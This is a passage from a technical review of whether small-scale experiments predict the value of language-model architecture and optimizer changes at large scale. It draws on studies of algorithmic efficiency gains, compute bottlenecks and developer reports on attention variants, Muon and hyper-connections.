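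These findings can be reconciled because comparing two designs requires less than forecasting a score. A forecast requires a known, regular relation between loss and score, while a comparison requires only that the relation be the same for both designs, even if it is irregular. The design that reaches a given loss with less compute then also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute, even if nobody can predict what those abilities are. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument. The 39% figure is therefore a problem for predicting what a frontier model will be able to do, but not necessarily for choosing between two architectures.

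Predicting abilities also takes larger runs than predicting loss. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict how often a model with 12 billion parameters would solve school mathematics problems. When they predicted from compute alone, they needed data from models trained with at least about 1% of the larger model's compute. For a run the size of Grok 4, 1% is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 29,000 times the compute of a 1.2-billion-parameter run in the re-test of Transformer modifications. The result comes from one family of models and 128 problems, so 1% is only a rough guide.

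The more serious challenge to loss as a yardstick comes from cases where the data are the same and the abilities differ anyway. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained all of them on the same web text for the same number of steps, then trained them further on language tasks. Three of their models ended the first stage with exactly the same loss:

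| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 0.7 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

Several differences between the studies could explain why Tay's team found such large gaps and Mayilvahanan's did not. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the first half of the model, and the MLP-Mixer replaces attention in that half with a fixed way of mixing tokens. Many questions in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, require the model to compare two passages, which is hard without flexible access to individual words. The Llama and Mamba models that Mayilvahanan's team compared may be more alike in what they can do. Only Tay's team trained its models further before testing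 them, and such training can change which of two methods does better, as it did for Muon and AdamW.

Sigmoid attention may be another such case, since it scored close to chance in the re-test by Zhao and colleagues despite a nearly normal loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few depend on finding a particular earlier word, so a design that is bad at this can make up for it on the many easy tokens. Equal loss is therefore most likely to mean equal ability when the two designs are trained on the same data, have similar access to earlier words, and go through the same later training and tests.

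Tay and colleagues also showed how much the ranking of architectures by loss can depend on model size. The table gives the loss of four architectures at five sizes. In most rows, the architectures use roughly similar compute.

| Size | Standard | Evolved | Gated linear unit | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
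| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | not reported |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, slightly outperformed the standard Transformer at the smallest size but did worse at every larger size. Performer, which approximates attention to reduce compute, did worse from the start, and the gap widened with size. The standard Transformer improved fastest as compute increased, and the team advises caution before spending heavily on designs that change attention drastically.

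The column for gated linear units shows that such trends can mislead. Their advantage shrank from 0.12 to nothing at the largest size, so someone extending the two curves would have rejected a change that nevertheless became standard. Tay's team used the same training settings for every model and reports one result for each, so poor tuning or chance may explain why the advantage disappeared.

A team can check with little compute whether two designs with equal loss also have equal task scores, as Lourie and colleagues did for Pre-Norm and Post-Norm. But this check works only for tasks that small models can already do. The Chinese developer MiniMax found that an attention design could pass the company's small-scale benchmarks and still have weaknesses that appeared only in larger models.

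## The historical record of gains that grow with compute

A small test can also make a good idea look worthless. Nobody can count these mistakes directly, because rejected ideas are rarely retested in larger models. Researchers have instead studied successful ideas and asked how much of their benefit would have appeared in small models.

### Rebuilding a 22,000-fold gain from its parts

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from data on published models that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In a November 2025 paper, since revised, Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which improvements make up this total. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

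| Newer component | Alternative | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMS normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | below 1.05 |

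None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and they overlap. The team also built a "Retro" Transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the team measured only 1.33 times. An old component may work badly among new ones, so testing it in an otherwise modern model exaggerates the benefit of its modern replacement.

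The total gain since the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, was 7.9× at this small scale. Multiplying this by estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts models (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) gives about 76×. A factor of 290 remains unexplained.

### The Transformer's growing lead

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best losses of each:

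Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 · C^-0.093

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 · C^-0.067

The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, far larger than the 1.05 between the old and modern Transformers. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage, so the gap widens from 7.9× to 29× as the target loss falls.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, the team used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total gain.

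| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes thus make up 88% of the gain that the team can reconstruct. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, which may itself be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the original estimate could be inflated about tenfold, because the developers with the most compute may also have had the best algorithms. A tenfold correction would reduce it to 2,200, below the reconstructed total.

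If the reconstruction is right, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas was really two old ones becoming more valuable as compute grew. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. A developer who had kept training at 10^16 FLOP would have gained a factor of only about 20 from algorithms, less than the 32 that Moore's law would give over ten years. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison using the larger numbers in the paper's first version. On those numbers, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400× for developers whose compute grew with the field and 155× for one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

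### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The 352× figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula, and nobody has trained one with anything close to 10^22 FLOP to check. The 29× gap also goes slightly beyond the data, because an LSTM on the fitted curve needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss. Within the range of the LSTM runs, the fitted gap grows from about 7× to about 14×.

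Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The gain also depends on the reference point. The team's scale-dependent factors imply that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. But on the same curves, a Retro Transformer could use about a 230th of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The second gain is smaller because the models are compared at a higher loss, where the curves are closer together.

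The statistical uncertainty of the exponents is at most 0.001, but the set-up could bias them by more. The team tuned only the learning rate, and each tuning run used just 5% of the recommended amount of text. It trained the LSTMs by passing corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers could attend to up to 128. The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens accounts for about 94% of the parameters in the largest LSTM and 44% in the largest Transformer. A comparison in which vocabulary dominates the small models could give the wrong slope, as it did for Kaplan's team. As the models grew, the Transformers also gained layers while the LSTMs kept a single one, so the compute spent on processing the text rose much faster in the Transformers. The team did try two-layer LSTMs, but they were worse at every size, so the gap is not simply due to a lack of depth.

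An essay in an Epoch AI newsletter offers a rival explanation, that most of the 22,000-fold gain came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and they train small models on the outputs of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of such training, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The essay concludes that data and scale-dependence probably both matter, and that neither clearly explains the whole gain. It also notes that models improved in the year before it was published with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by old ideas gaining value with scale.

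Other errors may run in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two other papers that estimate 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, with the gain still growing in both. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, so they are better evidence that the gain grows than of how large it is. Data filtering, by contrast, may lose value with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, found that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

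### Sorting advances by their need for compute

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago drew a stronger conclusion from the same history, that the largest advances cannot be found with little compute. *LLM-e Guess*, an earlier version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorts well-known advances into "compute-dependent" ones, which help only at high compute, and "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at any scale. The researchers estimated most of the gains from results in the papers that introduced the methods.

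| Advance | Estimated gain | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10–50× | dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8× | dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1× in training, up to 12× in use | dependent |
| FlashAttention | 2–4× | independent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7× | independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.7× | independent |

Some of these estimates are rough. The 11× for mixture-of-experts is the ratio of the chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which also differed in many other ways. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a team member's account of the work, suggests that compute-dependent advances may have produced about 99% of all historical gains.

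Multi-query attention is the team's clearest example of an advance whose value appeared late, but it is not a gain in training efficiency that grows with scale. In ordinary attention, each head has its own keys and values, and a model generating text must keep them all in memory. Multi-query attention lets all heads share one set, which divides this memory by the number of heads. The saving became important when developers began to run very large models. In the team's own training experiments, multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67 at about 50 million parameters and 0.93 at about 110 million, so it did worse than the baseline at both sizes. Its benefit was already measurable in the small models of 2019, where the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, though a team that measured only loss would have missed it.

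The experiments on compute-independent advances also fit the classification poorly. Foley and colleagues added layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention to a scaled-down GPT-2. FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data between kinds of memory. It cut the training time from 330 to 250 minutes, yet its gain was calculated as 0.71 to 0.81 because the team's formula counted better use of the chip as extra compute. All three together had a gain of 3.0 to 3.1, or about 3.5 if each training step counts as the same amount of compute. More than half of the benefit came from layer normalization, which Transformers have had since 2017 but the baseline lacked.

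Josephson reports the combined gain as about 3.5× in a model of about 165 million parameters, but the revised paper gives 3.48× at about 50 million parameters and 1.80× at about 110 million. A compute-independent gain should not fall by about half when the model roughly doubles in size. Tuning or chance could explain the drop, but the result does not support calling the gain compute-independent. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent advance that the team tested properly, and they tested it at sizes where its classification predicts no benefit. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relies partly on the literature, without tests at many scales.

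### Whether a small test would have missed the Transformer

The Transformer is the largest advance in both accounts, and small models were enough to show its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which are 2017 chips. Their largest Transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, some 850 times less than one of the 1.2-billion-parameter models in the re-test of Transformer modifications. At that scale, the Transformer was already far ahead, and its lead was visibly growing with compute.

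The team running these experiments already knew which design had won and which settings suit it. But the original Transformer did not need more compute than its rivals to show an advantage either, although learning how large that advantage would become did require scale. By the figures that Foley and colleagues use, the smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and did at least as well at translation as an earlier system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

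The largest gains may be the easiest to find early. Suppose a change makes no difference at 10^17 FLOP but yields a 100× gain at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute of Grok 4. If the gain grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, that factor is 1.6, and the gain is already 2.6× at 10^19 FLOP, which a well-tuned comparison would catch. By the same calculation, a change that yields only 2× at frontier scale yields 1.15× at 10^19 FLOP, which a small test could easily miss. Small tests would then be most likely to reject modest improvements. If gains multiply, a developer who missed seven 2× improvements would lose about as much as one who missed a single 100× improvement.

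The calculation fails for gains that do not grow steadily. The Chinchilla rule's estimated advantage over the Kaplan rule, for example, disappears around 10^19 FLOP before growing again. The calculation probably also fails for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Forethought notes that such training levels off much lower in small models, and Epoch AI similarly argues that training GPT-2 for step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time. Foley and colleagues also cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes. A single small comparison would have wrongly favoured the LSTM, though two fitted curves might have shown that the Transformer was catching up.

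Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent gains harder to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a badly built one in 2026 would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin, because even after losing 90% of a thousandfold gain it would keep a hundredfold gain. On this view, wrongly rejecting an idea mainly delays it. That is plausible if someone tries the idea again, but a negative result in a small model gives other researchers a reason not to retry it.

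### Has progress needed near-frontier experiments?

This question matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If only experiments close to frontier scale can show which ideas are good, a fixed supply of chips would hold back even an unlimited number of researchers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per worker. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and adding labour while compute stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives labour and compute equal weight, which makes the ceiling 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's speed of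 progress.

| Elasticity σ | Highest possible speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1× (more researchers do not help) |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71, close to an estimate for US manufacturing | about 6× |
| 0.83, the low end of Davidson's range for AI research | 32× |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 data. Its first model treats research compute as a single quantity, whatever the size of the experiments. This model gives σ = 2.58, implying that compute and labour readily replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee.

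The other model uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest runs grew so quickly, yet companies still devoted a rising share of their spending to these experiments. This model gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

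The two results rest on weak data, with only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second model. Once it cancels out, the estimate reflects only how the number of employees moved with wages and compute prices, which is little evidence of whether researchers could have managed with smaller experiments. The first model's estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different calculation lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line at 1.

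Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier compute is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This does not affect the estimate of σ as long as the fraction stays constant. But if researchers learn to extrapolate further as AI models grow, their second model overstates the bottleneck. The evidence on scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer suggests that researchers have become better at extrapolating, but not by how much.

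Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. Davidson argues that progress did not slow down, as it should have if it had depended on those experiments. Researchers may have extrapolated from experiments using ever smaller fractions of frontier compute, or found improvements that need no large experiments, such as better data or better software around the model.

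The weak point of this argument is the claim that progress did not slow down. Epoch AI collected estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency that range from 1.1× to 300×, which is too wide a range to rule out a substantial slowdown. The work of Gundlach and colleagues raises a further problem. If most of the measured gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule becoming more valuable as compute grew, measured progress could have stayed steady while researchers discovered new ideas more slowly. AI companies also employed many more people by the end of the period, and the additional work could have made up for a shortage of large experiments.

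Josephson replies to Davidson that leading companies can now test ideas on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is a small share of what a frontier run uses but would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago. A hundred H100s that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a week. That is a twenty-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, but almost twice what Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of a notable model in 2023. Josephson argues that experiments of this size are large enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains, so companies with a lot of compute keep an advantage even though they rarely experiment at frontier scale.

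Davidson and Josephson can both be right about the past, because one counts experiments by their size relative to the frontier and the other considers their absolute size. A gain that becomes visible at 10^22 FLOP does so whether the frontier is at 10^23 or 10^27, so more companies can find it as chips improve. But the gap in compute between that experiment and the final run keeps growing, which makes the size of the gain in the final run more uncertain.

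### Experiments that could settle it

Better historical statistics are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because companies publish little about their experiments. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials. One possible design would randomly assign different amounts of compute to comparable research teams, give them equal time to search for improvements, and then test all their proposals at the same larger scale. If the teams with little compute found improvements nearly as good as the other teams' improvements, small experiments would be an adequate substitute for large ones. The trial should also retest a random sample of the ideas each team rejected, because that is the only way to measure how many good ideas are lost in small tests.

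Epoch AI recommends repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with more compute and including changes to the data. Even a modest extension would help, because the fitted curves imply that the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer should reach about 50× by the time the LSTM has used 10^19 FLOP. If the gap stayed near 14×, that would mean the large historical gain was mostly a product of the extrapolation.

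## What developers found when they scaled up

AI companies hold much of the evidence missing from the historical record, and three Chinese developers have published some of it. MiniMax abandoned a type of attention that needs less compute after it performed disappointingly in a large model. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, scaled the Muon optimizer up to a trillion-parameter model, but had to fix it in the process. Moonshot and DeepSeek also use versions of two changes that did badly in the controlled re-test at 1.2 billion parameters.

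### Cheaper attention

Full attention compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Sliding-window attention reduces the number of comparisons by limiting each query to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, such as the last few thousand.

Linear attention covers the whole text but stores it differently. Without softmax, the weight of an earlier token is just its key multiplied by the current query, so the model can add up the earlier tokens in advance. In the simplest version, it keeps a table S and does two things for each new token with query q, key k and value v:

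S ← S + k·vᵀ, then output = qᵀ·S

Here k·vᵀ is the table of every number in k multiplied by every number in v. The work per token and the size of S both stay the same as the text gets longer. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Like the LSTM, linear attention has to compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, so it can lose exact details from far back. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some of their layers.

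### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax used such a hybrid in MiniMax-Text-01, but M2, two large models later, has full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the reversal in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The company's small hybrids had matched full attention on the benchmarks then in use, which covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long texts. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the model has to find one fact to know which fact to look for next.

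The engineers then built a proxy metric, a test that needed less compute and was meant to track this weakness, and changed the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They had not tested whether the metric would still track real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses. They also ran into serious, unexpected problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning on M1, the model between Text-01 and M2. Linear attention is far more sensitive to numerical precision than full attention.

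MiniMax's article gives no figures for the multi-hop deficit, so there are two possible explanations. The small hybrids may have been as good as small models with full attention, with the deficit growing as the models grew. Or the deficit may have been there from the start, and the benchmarks could not show it because small models fail at multi-hop reasoning with either kind of attention. Better tests would help only in the second case. The company also had practical reasons for choosing full attention, such as immature software for running linear attention quickly and for reusing text the model has already processed.

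The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes experiments in which MiniMax converted M2's architecture to a mix of sliding-window and full attention, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Extracting common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
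| Extracting common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Retrieving several items, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating into English with a grammar book as context | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Both columns describe models of the same size, so the gap on word extraction comes from text length, not parameter count. A developer could have approved this design based on MMLU and MATH at any model size. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that use sliding windows from the start. MiniMax's explanation is that the attention heads that retrieve earlier information form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. MiniMax was surprised that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS also uses sliding windows.

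After fine-tuning, the hybrid scored lower on most of the seven tests of AI agents, which often involve long texts, but higher on two. Some of these gaps are within the noise. On GAIA, the scores of 53.4 and 51.5 differ by two questions out of 103. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the hybrid scored 50.2 against 54.7, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. MiniMax says the compute needed for a statistically significant result grows steeply as tasks get harder.

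### Sparse attention in M3

The company continued its work on efficient attention with M2's successor, M3. M3 uses sparse attention, which keeps the whole text in memory but applies each token's attention to only selected parts of it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small index scores all earlier tokens and picks 16 blocks of 128. Ordinary softmax attention then runs on only those 2,048 tokens. Each block is either selected or not, so the usual training signal cannot improve the selection. The team instead trains the index to match the weights that the main attention gives to the selected tokens.

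With a million tokens of context, this takes 28.4 times less attention compute than full attention. By the team's formula for compute, the reduction levels off at about 32 times because the index still processes every earlier token. The measured speedup on H800 chips was 14.2 times for reading text and 7.6 times for generating it.

This time the company trained a matched pair of models, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. Each had 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. That took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP per model, more than 600 times the compute of a 1.2-billion-parameter run in the controlled re-test. The two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for the full-attention model. It scored 66.6 against 67.7 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 77.5 against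 75.0 on retrieval from 32K tokens.

Lai and colleagues also tested longer texts, using a model they had converted from full to sparse attention late in training. At 128K tokens, it came within 0.6 points of full attention on both of their overall measures. It scored 2.1 points lower on finding and ranking relevant passages, and 1.0 point lower on following a chain of variable assignments, a simple multi-hop task. The team lists long-context retrieval as a remaining gap. Still, nearly matching full attention at 128K is a very different result from the sliding-window hybrid's, probably because sparse attention can still reach any part of the text.

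Moonshot scaled up the kind of design that MiniMax had abandoned. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, of which 69 use a newer form of linear attention and 24 use full attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaces the full-attention layers with sparse attention. MiniMax's conclusion therefore applies to its own hybrids, with the tests and software of 2025, and does not show that linear attention fails at scale.

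### Muon at a trillion parameters

The Muon optimizer began in 2024 in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as fast as possible. Moonshot was the first to use it at a much larger scale, training Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for different parameters.

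It was unclear whether Muon would remain practical beyond that scale. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, estimated that with the distributed software of the time, Muon's matrix calculations would have added around 24 seconds to each step of a run like that of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. Over about a million steps, that comes to some nine months. Without duplicated work, the same calculations would have taken about 0.5% of the training time, so the problem was one of engineering rather than the method itself.

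The next obstacle was that attention scores could grow too large during training with Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that when Moonshot used plain Muon to train a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Softmax gives a token about 22,000 times as much weight as one that scores 10 points lower. With scores in the hundreds, a head may put all its weight on one token, and a small change in the parameters can move that weight to another. Scores this high often lead to spikes in the loss and sometimes to divergence. In Moonshot's experiments, such high scores occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW.

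QK-Norm, the usual remedy, did not fit K2's type of attention because it never stores full-size keys during inference. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, rescales the weights instead. After each update, if the largest score S that an attention head has produced exceeds a limit τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ/S) each. With τ = 100 and S = 400, both are halved, and the same inputs would give a score of 100. QK-Clip treats each head separately because only a few produce scores that are too large. Components that several heads share need slightly different treatment.

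With this addition, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and the run used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest scores quickly rose to the limit of 100, stayed there for about the first 30% of training, and then fell on their own.

Other developers have since met the same problem. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon and QK-Clip throughout, with the limit raised to 200 for long texts. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) traces the instability in a setup based on a 7-billion-parameter model to the way attention heads were handled together. Muon updates the queries of all heads as one matrix, and the model's normalization also controlled only their combined size, so a few heads could grow at the expense of the rest. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. For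 K3, Moonshot changed the optimizer to update each head independently. The problem therefore also occurs in smaller models, where a developer who knows what to look for can find it at much lower cost.

Muon clearly works at this scale, but how much of its speedup survives is harder to say. *Kimi K2* cites Moonlight's experiments for the claim that Muon substantially outperforms AdamW with equal compute, but there is no AdamW-trained version of K2 to compare it with. K2 therefore doesn't narrow the 1.1× to 1.4× range from the optimizer benchmarks.

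### New connections between layers

In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which otherwise passes through the model unchanged. Hyper-connections replace this total with several parallel ones, usually four, and mix them after every layer using a small table of learned weights. Because the mixing happens at every layer, its effects multiply. If each of 60 mixing steps amplified the signal by 14%, the signal would grow about 2,600-fold.

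Something similar happened at DeepSeek when Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with plain hyper-connections. They measured amplification of up to 3,000, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their repair requires every mixing table to have no negative entries, and each row and column to add up to 1. Mixing then takes weighted averages, which cannot amplify the signal, and multiplying such tables together preserves this property. The software makes all entries positive, then rescales rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, so the measured amplification reached 1.6 instead of 1. The repaired version, mHC, adds 6.7% to training time.

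| 27-billion-parameter model | Reasoning (BBH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.8 | 46.7 | 59.0 | 53.1 |
| Plain hyper-connections | 48.9 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 56.7 |
| mHC | 51.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 57.6 |

Even the unstable version beat the baseline on all eight tests, so size probably doesn't explain why the controlled re-test found a loss of 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and divergence at 3 billion. The re-test's simplified design or fixed training settings are more likely causes. The final loss with mHC was 0.021 below the baseline's, and Xie and colleagues found that the advantage shrank only slightly across models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They say that larger in-house runs confirmed this, but give no figures. DeepSeek later used mHC rather than the plain version in its V4 models, citing stability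 (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)).

In Moonshot's alternative, attention residuals, each layer uses its own softmax weights to combine the outputs of earlier layers, instead of receiving their plain sum. Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so the practical version groups layers into blocks and applies the weights to block totals. K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

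The evidence for attention residuals disagrees even more sharply with the re-test, in which they raised the loss by 13% and lowered scores by more than 6 points at both sizes. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a consistent improvement across model sizes. They also tested the change in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it improved scores on every task they evaluated. Raschka points out in *attention residuals* that they trained a separate pair of models for this test, since the released version of that model had ordinary connections.

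Moonshot has an interest in its own invention, so a second developer's result is stronger evidence. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised scores by 3 to 5 points on several benchmarks. The developer then used it in the final model.

A difference in implementation or settings is a more plausible explanation for these results than attention residuals helping only above 3 billion parameters. That would require a large loss at 1.2 billion, a slightly larger one at 3 billion and a gain soon after, and it would contradict Moonshot's finding of a consistent improvement. In its implementation, for example, the AliceAI team normalizes the earlier outputs before calculating the weights, because otherwise layers with large outputs would get more weight just for being large. A rebuilt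 version can easily get such a detail wrong, though it is not known whether that happened here.

### How developers choose what to scale

Developers commonly use a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size in which a change must keep its advantage at each step. Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, described the process in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*). He said researchers have long lists of ideas, try them at several scales and spend much of their time working out why something failed. The trend across sizes held well for some changes, but "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". Researchers therefore had to use trend lines and intuition to guess which ideas to take further.

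According to Douglas, one reason to keep training large models regularly is that a team that improves efficiency only on small models, one change after another, may drift towards a design that no longer scales, and it won't notice until it trains a large one. Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini program about five times as fast.

That was before most of the work on optimizers and transfer rules described earlier, so the guesses may be better informed now. Xin, for instance, tested Muon's weight decay using the protocol for the MAI-Base-2 model, tuning each method separately and keeping the amount of text per active parameter the same at every rung. But in its 2026 report, MiniMax still calls the link between proxy metrics and real performance "fragile" and warns that it may fail at larger scales or on new kinds of tasks.

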